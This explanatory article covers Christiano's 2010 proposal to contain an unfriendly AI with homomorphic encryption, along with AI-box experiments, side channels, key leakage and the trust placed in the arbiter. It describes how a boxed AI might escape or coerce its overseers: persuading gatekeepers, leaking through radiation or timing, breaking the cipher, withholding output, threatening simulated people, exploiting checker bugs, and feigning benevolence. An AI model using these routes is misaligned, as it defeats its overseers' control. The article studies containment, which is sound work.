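# Paul Christiano's "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI" and homomorphic encryption as AI containment

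## AI boxing and homomorphic encryption before December 2010

A cryptographic box is a proposed way to contain a dangerous artificial intelligence by running it in encrypted form, so that the computer around it handles only unreadable data until someone with a secret key decrypts a result. Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems safe goals), put the idea forward in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a December 2010 post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the future of AI. The post drew on an old argument about whether anyone could keep a very intelligent program "in a box", meaning any arrangement that limits how the program can affect the world outside its computer. It also drew on a recent result in cryptography, Craig Gentry's 2009 construction, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without being able to read it.

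### Boxing and Friendly AI

The argument for boxing an advanced AI is that, if nobody can yet tell whether it is safe, its programmers could run it on sealed hardware, with one communications channel to themselves, and let it out only when they are satisfied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described roughly this proposal on a 2002 web page in order to argue against it.

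In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) worried mostly about indifference. They argued that a superintelligent AI might take the energy and materials that people live on simply because it had other uses for them. They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. If so, good behaviour in a box is poor evidence of good behaviour outside it, and programmers who wait until they are convinced that an AI is safe may still be fooled.

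The same authors used "Friendly AI" for AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". Yudkowsky had already given the term a book-length treatment in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, but LessWrong readers still argued over what it meant. The site's wiki entry, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, for a time defined a Friendly AI as one with a positive rather than a negative effect on humanity. One contributor objected that a lucky coin toss would then make an AI Friendly, and gave the example of an AI that flips a fair coin, destroys humanity on heads and solves a mathematical conjecture on tails. Vladimir Nesov, who had defended the wording, answered that one judges such a system by what one expects of it, not by how the coin fell. So both thought Friendliness could be assessed before the machine was switched on. The capital F marked a technical term,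 and "unfriendly" covered any superintelligence that fell short of the standard, even one with no ill will. "AI alignment" displaced this vocabulary from about 2015.

Yudkowsky objected to boxing on the grounds that the people outside are the weak point. He argued that an AI could talk its way out through a text-only terminal if it thought faster and better than a human. His opponents replied that they could always say no. To test this, he played the AI in private chats with Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in for the whole session of at least two hours, but both let him out.

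After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for any that might follow. The player acting as the AI may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy so that later readers could not see the winning argument and tell themselves it would have failed on them. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a mailing-list message, he explained that he only wanted to refute people who said they could not imagine anything that would persuade them against their will.

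Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered stakes in the thousands of dollars, and reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that he won the first and lost the other two. The AI was therefore released in three of five games, but these can't establish a failure rate because the opponents were hand-picked and there are no transcripts. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The two losses may mean that gatekeepers are harder to persuade when releasing the AI costs them real money, though five games are too few to tell. Still, an ordinary human persuaded people who had said beforehand that even a superhuman AI could not, which is modest evidence against any box whose last safeguard is a person reading what the AI writes. This evidence doesn't apply to a box whose output nobody reads.

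Even if nobody reads the AI's output, the computer running it gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation. Christiano's post identifies these emissions as the remaining leak and notes that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. Engineers call such an unintended path for information a side channel. Bird and Layzell reported something similar in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. They used an evolutionary search, which automatically tries out and selects circuit designs, to arrange a network of transistors, and the resulting circuit picked up and used radio waves from nearby PCs. This shows that ordinary computers radiate enough for a handful of components to exploit, and that a blind search can find the channel. It is not evidence that a program could deliberately shape its own computer's emissions to do something useful to it. But shielding only stops the channels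 that somebody has thought of, and an AI more intelligent than the shield's builders might find others.

### Computing on data one cannot read

Unlike a wall, encryption protects a message even when an eavesdropper can collect all of the encrypted text, or ciphertext, because he can't make sense of it. In a public-key scheme, the owner generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt it. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, an introductory account of his work, Gentry compares the public key to a padlock that its owner hands out freely, which anyone can snap shut but only she can open.

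Cryptographers use a game to define what it means for an adversary to learn nothing from a ciphertext. The adversary picks two messages, receives an encryption of one chosen at random, and guesses which it is. The scheme has semantic security if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than blind guessing, which succeeds half the time. More exactly, an adversary is efficient if its running time is bounded by some polynomial in the security parameter λ, which fixes the length of the keys. Every efficient adversary's success rate must be at most 1/2 + ε, where ε eventually falls below 1/λ^k for every constant k. A distinguisher is an efficient test that beats this bound, so a scheme is semantically secure if it has no distinguisher.

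Encryption must therefore be randomized. If each message had only one ciphertext, the adversary could encrypt both candidates with the public key and see which one matched. It also follows that nobody without the secret key can tell whether two ciphertexts encrypt the same message.

No one has proved such security unconditionally for schemes of this kind. Cryptographers instead show how to turn any successful distinguisher into an efficient solution to a mathematical problem believed to be hard. The scheme's security therefore depends on the computational assumption that no efficient solution exists.

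With most encryption, a person who lacks the secret key can do nothing useful to a ciphertext. One early exception was basic RSA, the public-key system of the late 1970s, in which multiplying two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the product of the two messages. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos asked whether some scheme might permit every computation on encrypted data, and suggested that a customer could then store encrypted data with an untrusted company and still have the company answer questions about it. They could not find a secure scheme. For three decades cryptographers had only schemes that allowed addition alone, multiplication alone, or both with either a severe limit on the formulas or an explosion in the size of the ciphertexts.

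*Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (Gentry, 2009) gave the first workable construction of a fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme. Besides the usual procedures for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting, an FHE scheme has a fourth, Evaluate, which takes the public key, a function f and ciphertexts of some messages, and produces a ciphertext of f applied to those messages. The result must be no longer, and no harder to decrypt, for a complicated f than for a simple one. Without this requirement, Evaluate could just append a description of f to the ciphertexts, and the key holder would have to decrypt them and compute f herself.

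This flexibility can weaken schemes that encrypt without randomness, and researchers found faster attacks on them. But the definition of semantic security needs no change for a homomorphic scheme, because Evaluate uses no secret and an adversary could always have run it.

### A toy example

Gentry's construction takes some algebra, but he and three colleagues soon found a relative of it that needs only whole numbers. In the scheme of van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, the secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, one picks random numbers q and r, with r small, and computes

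c = pq + 2r + m.

To decrypt, one divides c by p and checks whether the remainder, 2r + m, is odd or even. Since 2r is even, an odd remainder means m = 1. The remainder is the ciphertext's noise, its distance from a multiple of p.

This example uses p = 101, which is far too small to be secure, and remainders between 0 and 100. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 707 + 6 + 1 = 714. With q = 5 and r = 2, it becomes 505 + 4 + 1 = 510. A person who does not know p can still add and multiply these numbers.

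| Ciphertext | Remainder (mod 101) | Decrypted bit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 510 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 714 + 510 = 1224 | 12 | 0 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 714 × 510 = 364140 | 35 | 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| 364140 × 510 = 185711400 | 74 | 0 (wrong) | 1 AND 1 AND 1 = 1 |

Adding ciphertexts adds their noises. The sum of two numbers is odd exactly when one is odd and the other even, so addition performs the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both"). Multiplying ciphertexts multiplies their noises, and a product is odd only when both factors are odd, so multiplication performs AND.

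In the last row, the true noise is 7 × 5 × 5 = 175. This is over the limit of 101, so the division takes away one further 101 and leaves 74. Because 101 is odd, removing it once turns an odd number into an even one, and the bit flips. (Van Dijk and colleagues take the remainder nearest to zero, which here is −27. That is odd and gives the right bit, but only by luck, since the noise also exceeds their limit of p/2.) Multiplication reaches the limit much faster than addition does, because adding two noises of similar size lengthens them by about one binary digit, while multiplying them doubles the number of digits.

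To make this a public-key scheme, the owner publishes a list of encryptions of zero. Suppose the list contains 307 (three times 101, plus 4) and 810 (eight times 101, plus 2). Anyone can then encrypt a 1 by adding up some of the entries and adding 1, such as 307 + 810 + 1 = 1118. The owner divides 1118 by 101, gets a remainder of 7, and reads a 1 because 7 is odd.

At this size, an attacker could try every p until all the published numbers left small even remainders, so real use requires much larger numbers. One setting Gentry suggests has noise of λ binary digits, a secret p of λ² digits and a multiplier q of λ⁵ digits. If the published numbers were exact multiples of p, Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors would quickly reveal p. The noise defeats that method, and the scheme's security depends on the assumption that no other efficient method recovers p from near-multiples.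 Van Dijk and colleagues report that cryptographers had widely believed schemes of this form were bound to be insecure, but show that a suitable choice of sizes defeats all the attacks then known. This is respectable evidence of security but not proof, and every scheme in this family depends on a similar assumption.

### Noise and bootstrapping

Gentry's 2009 construction replaces the multiples of 101 with a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. He used "ideal" lattices, whose algebraic structure allows multiplication as well as addition. A ciphertext is a lattice point plus a short error vector that carries the message. The secret key is a good description of the grid, which lets its holder subtract the lattice point and read the error. Gentry assumed that nobody can do this efficiently with the public key, a bad description of the same grid. The error grows with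 each operation, as the noise does in the toy example, and decryption fails once the error passes a certain length.

A scheme with this defect is only "somewhat" homomorphic. Decrypting the noisy ciphertext and encrypting the message again would remove the noise, but that requires the secret key. Gentry's solution, which he named bootstrapping, was to carry out the decryption itself under encryption. The owner makes a second key pair and publishes the first secret key encrypted under the second public key. A worker who holds a noisy ciphertext encrypts its digits under the second public key too, then uses Evaluate to run the decryption procedure on the encrypted key and the encrypted digits. The result is a ciphertext of the original bit under the second key. Decryption removes the old noise, but running it under encryption adds some new noise. The procedure helps as long as the new noise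 leaves room for at least one more operation. The worker performs that operation, then refreshes the ciphertext again with a third key pair, and so on.

Gentry describes a jeweller who does not trust her workers and has them assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes, whose gloves stiffen after a minute. She gives each worker a series of boxes, with the key to the first locked inside the second, and the key to the second inside the third. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the whole box into the next one, unlocks it there, and continues with the new gloves. The method fails if unlocking alone takes the full minute.

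In the scheme over the integers, decryption at first required more multiplication than the noise allowance permitted. With the sizes above, multiplying about λ fresh ciphertexts together exhausts the allowance, but decryption multiplies two long numbers, which requires products of about λ² encrypted bits. Gentry's remedy, in both versions, was to shift part of the work to whoever produces the ciphertext. In the integer version, the owner publishes a long list of numbers and keeps secret which few of them add up to 1/p. The worker multiplies the ciphertext by every number on the list beforehand, so decryption only has to add up a small selection of the results. Because the published list is a hint about the secret key, security also depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently pick out the hidden selection.

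If each layer of the computation uses a fresh key pair, the owner must decide in advance how deep the computation may go. A single pair is enough if it is safe to publish a secret key encrypted under its own public key, a property cryptographers call circular security. Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme that exploited such an encrypted key, but circular security is typically hard to prove.

### From two operations to any program

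XOR and AND are enough for any computation. They can express NOT and OR, since NOT x is x XOR 1, and x OR y is (x XOR y) XOR (x AND y). Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute any function of a fixed number of bits, and a program that runs for T steps becomes a circuit of roughly T gates, up to a factor that grows like log T.

The machine cannot read an encrypted condition to choose a branch, so the circuit computes both branches and combines the results. If c is the condition and a and b are the two results, then (c AND a) XOR ((NOT c) AND b) equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Loops run for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The computation must also touch every piece of its input, because skipping a piece would reveal that it did not matter. The length of the output must be fixed in advance too, with the output padded or cut to fit. All this is inefficient, but it keeps the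 sequence of operations the same whatever the encrypted data may be.

So far the function has been public and only the data secret. To hide the function too, one treats it as data. Take the smallest case, a "program" that maps two bits x and y to one bit. Four bits describe it completely, namely its answers t₀₀, t₀₁, t₁₀ and t₁₁ to the four possible inputs. A fixed, public formula then runs any such program, with addition standing for XOR:

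t₀₀(1+x)(1+y) + t₀₁(1+x)y + t₁₀x(1+y) + t₁₁xy.

The formula computes XOR if the four bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and AND if they are 0, 0, 0, 1. Someone who evaluates it on encrypted t's performs the same additions and multiplications in either case and cannot tell which program they have run.

An interpreter is a known procedure that reads a program's code and carries out its instructions. Written as a circuit for a fixed number of steps, it can take as encrypted input the code of any program up to a given size, along with the program's data. Gentry mentioned this use in passing, for a customer who wants to search encrypted files without the storage company learning what the search is for. Whether the program is a keyword search or an AI, the machine's operator learns only how many steps he has run and, as Christiano's post notes, how long the source code is.

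## The December 2010 proposal and its security argument

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano imagines that someone presents the design of a self-improving AI, which he calls Hal. Hal is probably indifferent to people and might do enormous damage if run without safeguards, but it is clever enough to design a Friendly AI. Christiano wants to get the Friendly AI's design without giving Hal any other influence on the world. He assumes "optimistically" that researchers already have an automatic test that certifies some AIs as Friendly. Many readers thought this test was the hardest part of the plan.

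Christiano first describes his ideal device, a cage where Hal can think and study data. The cage also holds a tamper-proof arbiter, a simple program that applies the test. Hal may give the arbiter the code of one AI. If the code passes, the arbiter destroys Hal, puts the new AI in its place and lets it send one message out. Christiano then uses fully homomorphic encryption in place of the cage.

### The scheme step by step

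The scheme needs two computers, or at least two separate roles. The key holder's computer makes the keys, encrypts and decrypts, while the evaluating computer has only the public key and ciphertexts.

| Step | Computer | What becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Make the keys, then encrypt Hal's code and data | key holder's | nothing |
| Run Hal for a fixed time | evaluating | nothing |
| Keep Hal's encrypted output and delete the rest of Hal | evaluating | nothing |
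| Run the arbiter on the encrypted output | evaluating | nothing |
| Decrypt the arbiter's verdict | key holder's | one bit, pass or fail |
| On a pass, run the new AI | evaluating | nothing |
| Decrypt the new AI's message | key holder's | the message |

The arbiter is a public program, but because its input is encrypted, its verdict is encrypted too. If Hal's output fails, the operator does nothing more and the output stays unread. If it passes, people read only the new AI's message, not its code. Christiano later called the picture of an arbiter in the cage a little misleading. He preferred to think of Hal passing a slip of paper to a censor, who deals with it after Hal is gone.

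Christiano accepted a commenter's complaint that the talk of Friendly AI distracted from the cryptography, and in a later edit he presents the scheme as a way to quarantine any dangerous and sophisticated code "at great expense". The arbiter can then be any automatic filter. If a problem has a single correct answer that a program can check, the operator asks Hal for the answer and decrypts it only if it passes. For example, if the task is to list the prime factors of a large number in ascending order, Hal can only supply the right list or withhold it. Christiano acknowledges in the edit that if many answers would pass, as with proofs of a theorem, Hal can influence its readers by choosing among them.

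### Why an encrypted AI should have no effect

One commenter did not see how encryption would restrain Hal, since an encrypted program still understands its own inputs and outputs. Christiano replied that such a program cannot affect the world until somebody brings it the secret key. If Hal's thoughts affected anything outside the machine, an observer could learn something about those thoughts from the effect, which the encryption is supposed to make impossible.

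The argument is a reduction, meaning it turns any success by Hal into a successful attack on the encryption. Let H be Hal's code and data, and let B be a harmless program padded to the same length. The evaluating computer runs either one through the same interpreter for the same number of steps. For any instrument outside the computer, such as a thermometer, a radio receiver or a camera in the street, let p_H be the probability that it reads 1 when the computer runs H, and p_B the probability that it reads 1 when the computer runs B.

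An adversary can use this instrument to play the game that defines semantic security. He submits H and B as his two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, runs it and looks at the instrument. If it reads 1 he guesses H, and otherwise he guesses B. His chance of being right is

½ p_H + ½ (1 − p_B) = ½ + ½ (p_H − p_B).

Suppose the instrument reads 1 with probability p_H when the encrypted program is Hal and p_B when it is the harmless program. If p_H is 60% and p_B is 50%, an attacker who guesses "Hal" whenever the instrument reads 1, and "harmless" otherwise, is right 55% of the time. Semantic security limits his advantage over blind guessing to a negligible amount ε, so p_H and p_B can differ by at most 2ε. The bound applies to disasters as well as faint signals, because the instrument could be a camera that tells a ruined street from an intact one.

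The schemes of the time encrypted single bits, and Hal's code would have many. The argument still works because the adversary can change H into B one bit at a time. If the code has n bits and the instrument's readings for H and B differ by δ, then at least one of these changes must shift the reading by at least δ/n. The adversary can use that change to distinguish an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1.

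The calculation does not depend on how clever Hal is, because any plan Hal forms during the run follows from its code and data, which the operator fixed before encrypting them. Christiano wrote in the comments, "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right."

### What the argument requires

The evaluating computer must handle only ciphertext. An unencrypted copy of Hal's code exists temporarily on the computer that encrypts it, but nobody runs it there. Christiano agreed that such code is probably dangerous just by existing, but argued that running it in the box is no worse. The reduction also compares two runs in which nobody outside knows which program is in the machine. The encryption does not stop people from stealing or sabotaging the machine because they know it holds Hal.

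Christiano asked that the AI be "sufficiently isolated" from the secret key. But bootstrapping gives the evaluating computer an encrypted copy of that key, so the box also depends on circular security unless the operator prepares a chain of keys long enough for the whole run.

The box has to run for a fixed time, even if Hal finishes early. If the box stopped as soon as Hal finished, Hal could send a message by choosing when to finish. A choice among a million possible moments carries about 20 bits.

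The computational assumption must also hold at the key length in use. Semantic security is a statement about algorithms, but the adversary in the reduction relies on a physical instrument and its surroundings. The proof therefore covers the instrument only if a computer could simulate both in reasonable time. A quantum computer can probably efficiently simulate any physical process, but an ordinary one probably can't, so for full generality the encryption has to withstand quantum computers. Christiano listed the ways he might be wrong: a mistake in the proof, an unknown law of physics, a lattice problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently, or attacks that run faster in practice than he expected.

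Even if all these conditions hold, the guarantee does not cover anything the key holder decrypts. Hal helps determine the verdict, which is a single bit. If the verdict is a pass, the operator also reads a message, whose safety depends entirely on the arbiter's test.

### Encryption and obfuscation

Several commenters doubted that homomorphic encryption could hide a program. One cited *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), in which Barak and colleagues proved that no general method of obfuscation exists. An obfuscated program is unreadable, but anyone can still run it and see its unencrypted output. The commenter took the proof to mean that Gentry's method could hide the data Hal worked on but not Hal's code. Christiano replied that the code is data too, because an interpreter takes it as input, and that the commenter had confused encryption with obfuscation.

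An example from the impossibility proof shows why the difference matters. A program P contains two long random numbers, a and b, and outputs b when its input is a, and 0 otherwise. A second program, Q, takes the code of another program as input and outputs 1 if that code turns a into b. Someone who can only try inputs on P and Q will practically never find a, so they can't tell P from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has runnable code for both, however scrambled, can run Q on P's code and get 1. They then know that P doesn't always output 0, which they would practically never learn by trying inputs, so no obfuscator can hide everything about P and Q.

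Under homomorphic encryption he can also feed P to Q, but the answer comes out encrypted, so he can't tell whether it is 1 or 0. The impossibility result therefore doesn't affect running Hal, but it matters when somebody wants to get an answer out without an ordinary secret key.

### Heat, radio and pauses

Another commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* imagined Hal noticing that one of the processor's instructions gives off radiation, and using that instruction to tamper with a nearby wireless network. Christiano answered that the processor executes only the interpreter, and that Hal is the interpreter's encrypted input. The machine still gives off heat and radio waves, but it executes the same instructions in the same order whatever Hal does, and the numbers it handles have no detectable pattern that depends on Hal.

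A more careful suggestion was that Hal might learn the public key and encrypt one thing after another until it found a ciphertext with a useful pattern. Hal would then know what to think to put that pattern on the hardware. The reply was that encryption is randomized, so Hal can't predict which ciphertexts will represent its thoughts as long as the random numbers the key holder used stay as secret as the private key. Knowing the public key is harmless, because the adversary in the security game also has it when he picks his messages.

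Years later a commenter suggested that Hal might send messages through timing, by pausing or running in a tight loop to spell out Morse code in long and short computations. Real cryptographic software leaks secrets through the time it takes, and the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre let programs learn things they should not. Christiano replied that there is no way to give an encrypted program the ability to pause. If Hal loops or gives up, the evaluating computer performs exactly the same operations as it would have otherwise.

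He added a more general reason why the comparison fails. Timing attacks work against a computer that is using a secret. Cryptographers who analyse homomorphic encryption assume that the evaluating computer is hostile and reports everything it sees to the adversary. Leaks from its fan or wiring can't give the adversary any more information, so the computer "can be as imperfect as you want".

The key holder's computer has no such protection, because the proof assumes that it leaks nothing, which is hard to ensure. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) gives the example of Kyber, a lattice-based scheme that the US standards agency NIST adopted as ML-KEM. Kyber's reference software needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, and most other Kyber libraries needed patches too. Kyber is not a homomorphic scheme, but if specialists let secrets leak from such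 widely studied software, the makers of a one-off box could easily do the same when generating its keys or decrypting its verdict.

### Breaking the cipher

Many readers expected a superintelligence to break the encryption. One remarked that people had broken, or expected to break, every cryptographic scheme so far. Another, AstroCJ, feared that Hal would learn to factor large numbers. Christiano pointed out that Gentry's scheme depends on a lattice problem, not on factoring, but agreed that nobody knew whether that problem was really hard.

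Suppose Hal works out, inside the box, an efficient method for recovering secret keys. The discovery alone does not let Hal out, because it is encrypted like all of Hal's other thoughts and Hal never sees the ciphertexts it would want to manipulate. But the proof depends on the assumption that no efficient method exists, whether or not anyone has found one. If one does exist, the box may still hold in practice, but the proof no longer applies.

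AI systems have since become good at finding such methods. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always been in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

Another discovery, closer to homomorphic encryption, came from a research version of Anthropic's Claude, which found a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes the attack as quasi-polynomial, meaning that its running time grows far more slowly than exponentially as the lattices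 get larger. It is still far too slow to be practical at the sizes now in use. The panel estimated that breaking even the lowest security levels of the NIST standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers, and none of any kind on unstructured lattices. CIRG takes the findings as evidence in favour of unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

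In 2010 Christiano described Gentry's 2009 scheme as "conjecturally secure against quantum adversaries", but the cr.yp.to blog reports that a quantum computer could break it in polynomial time with the usual choice of ideal lattice. A 2025 paper by Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song gives the details. Their estimate of the attack's speed relies on an unproved conjecture in number theory, though the blog's author considers the evidence for it overwhelming. A cryptographic box built today would have to use a different scheme.

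A quantum attack does not give Hal an immediate way out if there is no quantum computer near the box. But if the operator keeps a rejected output, somebody could decrypt it later. Martin notes that governments already worry that somebody may collect encrypted data now and decrypt it in ten years. One commenter asked whether Hal might itself be a quantum program. Christiano said that he would run Hal on a classical computer, and that Gentry's procedure would destroy any quantum computation anyway.

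Christiano claimed only a significant chance that the schemes were completely secure, and thought that if they weren't, "we lost nothing except a small amount of time". That is true only if people would have run Hal anyway. If they run it only because they trust the box, a false security assumption could lead to great harm.

Christiano also hoped for a security proof that needs no unproven assumption. Secure homomorphic encryption can exist only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and nobody has proved this. Even if P ≠ NP, one commenter put the chance that secure homomorphic encryption exists at about 75%. Christiano thought it plausible that someone would find an unconditional proof for boxes long before settling P versus NP, because the operator of a box controls the adversary's code, which makes the task easier than general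 encryption. In another comment, though, he called the hope of unconditionally secure schemes "sort of hopelessly optimistic".

### Bugs and ordinary sandboxes

Proving that an encryption scheme is secure does not rule out mistakes in the software. One commenter observed that programmers often introduce bugs when they implement encryption, and that few people would review a tool written only to contain one AI. Christiano admitted that proving a whole implementation correct was far beyond the tools of 2010, though he expected this to change before anyone built an advanced AI. He thought careful programmers could already write a correct implementation with reasonable confidence. In his view, most failures come from the complicated systems around the cryptography, and here the surrounding system would be very simple.

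The record of lattice software since then gives less reason for confidence. The cr.yp.to blog describes NIST's post-quantum competition as "the largest regression ever in the quality of cryptographic software". But a bug matters much more in some parts of a cryptographic box than in others. A flaw in the program on the evaluating computer will probably just ruin the answer, because that program holds no secrets and Hal can't choose ciphertexts that would trigger the flaw. A bug in generating the keys, encrypting Hal or decrypting the verdict could remove the protection entirely, as could someone running a forgotten unencrypted copy of Hal. The arbiter also has to be correct, since Hal chooses its input.

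Other commenters wanted to skip the encryption, run the AI in an ordinary sandbox (software that restricts what a program can reach), and wipe the memory afterwards. One trusted a system that "simply denies access based on a bit flag" far more than a cryptosystem, because such a system is easier to check. He also warned that an AI might understand its own hardware better than its builders do, so adding barriers that merely look confusing to people would not help.

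This view is reasonable for escapes through software, which a small, proven sandbox would stop with far less computation. But in a sandbox the processor works directly on Hal's unencrypted thoughts, so its heat and radiation depend on what Hal thinks, and a permission flag can't prevent that. Christiano said he wanted encryption so that nobody could object that "there will always be something you haven't thought of". The case for encryption therefore depends on how seriously one takes physical channels. One sceptic thought that if an AI could destroy the world through the heat of its processor, the only real solution was not to run it.

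### A key that opens only approved outputs

In the basic scheme, the key holder can decrypt anything. One commenter expected that an operator would eventually decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity. The box would then depend on a human gatekeeper again, as in Yudkowsky's games. Christiano agreed that curiosity was a problem, but noted that people who have Hal's code could just as well run it without a box. He proposed destroying the original key and keeping a "gimped" one that decrypts only legitimate outputs.

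Christiano had another reason for getting rid of the key. Computers that use a secret key give off traces of it as radiation. Hal was to receive whatever information about the world it wanted, and a powerful enough AI might reconstruct the key from detailed sensor recordings. The security proof would then no longer apply, because it assumes that Hal's thoughts don't depend on the secret key. Collecting all of Hal's data before making the key would prevent this particular attack. Christiano also suggested doing the key computations on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably guarantee that nothing leaked. He wrote in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that a formal proof of security would require shredding the key, so that an AI could recover it only by interacting with the shreds.

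A restricted key for checkable answers might be a program containing the secret key. It would decrypt any ciphertext the operator gave it, check the answer, and print the answer only if it was correct. An operator who could read this program could extract the key, so the program would have to be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues had ruled out an obfuscation method that works for every program, but Christiano noted that their proof does not rule out obfuscating particular programs or using quantum methods.

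In one comment, Christiano had "high confidence" that capable people could devise such a key if they took an interest. In another, he agreed that the key was probably impossible with classical computers but said he had "reasonably good evidence" that it was possible with quantum ones. He gave no construction in either comment, although cryptographers later proposed a weaker kind of obfuscation that might work. Even with a restricted key, the operator would still depend on the arbiter's test, because the key would open any output that passed the test, including a harmful one.

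## The output check and Christiano's follow-up post

Even if the encryption holds, Christiano's plan yields a Friendly AI only if the arbiter can recognise one. Yudkowsky raised this problem in the first comment on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. The plan helps only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and verify an AI it designs, but cannot yet build a Friendly AI directly. He thought this combination very unlikely.

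Yudkowsky did expect proofs to play a part in building a Friendly AI. Well-meaning programmers would start with a fairly stupid program and use proofs to show that their intentions survived a billion self-modifications. Such proofs can only preserve good intentions that are already there. A finished AI from a hostile designer has no trusted starting point, so verifying it would take considerably stronger techniques. One commenter thought that anyone who understood both Friendliness and intelligence that well could build a Friendly AI instead. Another replied that Yudkowsky had argued for years that Friendly AI is far harder to build than AI in general, so there could be a long period in which people can build only the dangerous kind.

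Christiano thought people were very unlikely to build a Friendly AI before a hostile one, and wrote that if he and Yudkowsky were both right, "we are in trouble". He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps if a superintelligence writes the proof. Researchers would need a formal language that can express Friendliness and a program to check proofs in it, while Hal would have to find both the AI and the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A commenter imagined a system of equations whose every solution encodes a Friendly AI. People might be unable to solve it, but anyone could test a proposed solution by substituting it into the equations.

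This reply replaces the problem of finding a Friendly AI with the problem of defining one, which Christiano conceded might be just as hard. He also conceded that the arbiter's test must never give a false positive, because "you have a transhuman looking for pathologically bad cases". A test that wrongly passes one program in a billion would be excellent for programs written in good faith, but Hal would search for the program that it wrongly passes. Wrongly rejecting a good AI only wastes a run. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems decisive against the original goal as long as nobody can state precisely what Friendliness is, but it doesn't apply to problems whose answers a simple program can already check.

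### Refusal, hostages and temptation

Hal might also decline to help. One commenter compared it to an inventor whom a dictator has locked in a dungeon and ordered to build a superweapon. The inventor would stall, show off prototypes and ask for more materials. Hal can't do this in a cryptographic box, because nobody sees its work in progress, but it can output nothing. Another commenter wrote that even one bit gives Hal too much control "if we need the bit to be set to 1". Outputting nothing may even be Hal's best move, because the operators may then try a similar design with more computing power, and a near-twin of Hal is more likely to serve Hal's goals than any Friendly AI would be.

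A stranger objection concerned simulated people. Suppose the operators believe that the AI can create humanlike minds inside the box, is willing to hurt them, and knows the operators don't want them harmed. Once the AI is running, the operators have reason to fear that switching it off will kill these people, or that the AI will torture them until someone releases it. The AI doesn't have to send a message, because the operators can work out the threat for themselves.

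Christiano answered that if an AI can manipulate people's moral values without communicating, it can do so before anyone boxes it or can even design it. A commenter thought that a running machine would still affect people more than a hypothetical one. Another suggested choosing guards with no sympathy for simulated people, and was told that the AI would find something else to tempt them with, such as a get-rich-quick scheme that really worked. Encryption doesn't remove the moral problem, since the operators can't look inside to see whether there are any victims. But Hal can't find out whether its threat is working either, and the run ends at a fixed time whatever it does. Operators who take the possibility seriously therefore have a reason not to start the machine.

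Operators may also give in to temptation without being threatened. Christiano's limited key was meant to stop them from decrypting a rejected output out of curiosity. But he couldn't believe that the quarantine would last long if a boxed AI did productive work for society. He thought people would almost certainly let the AI out, even though it had never said anything to them. The only real hope he saw was to use it to solve Friendliness before many people knew it existed.

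### How far the arbiter can be trusted

One commenter asked why a superintelligence that could corrupt a human couldn't corrupt the arbiter. Christiano replied that Hal's only contact with the arbiter is a string of bits of an agreed length, and that programmers can prove how a simple enough program will treat any such string. His rule was that the arbiter should never be more powerful than the programmers can verify. Another commenter suggested using several arbiters. If two arbiters each have a 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, Hal can fool both only 25% of the time. The reply was that nobody could be confident the flaws were independent.

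The simplest useful arbiter is a proof checker, a program that reads a mathematical proof and tests whether each step follows the rules. One critic argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that every such program has inputs that will break it. But the theorem concerns statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove. A checker only has to reject any supposed proof with an invalid step, which doesn't require settling those statements.

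Ordinary bugs are a better reason to doubt the output check. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano's follow-up post, jsteinhardt first guessed that good methods leave one error per million lines of code, then corrected this to about one per ten thousand. At that rate, a checker of a thousand lines has roughly a 10% chance of containing an error, though Hal could not exploit every error.

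### One bit from each copy

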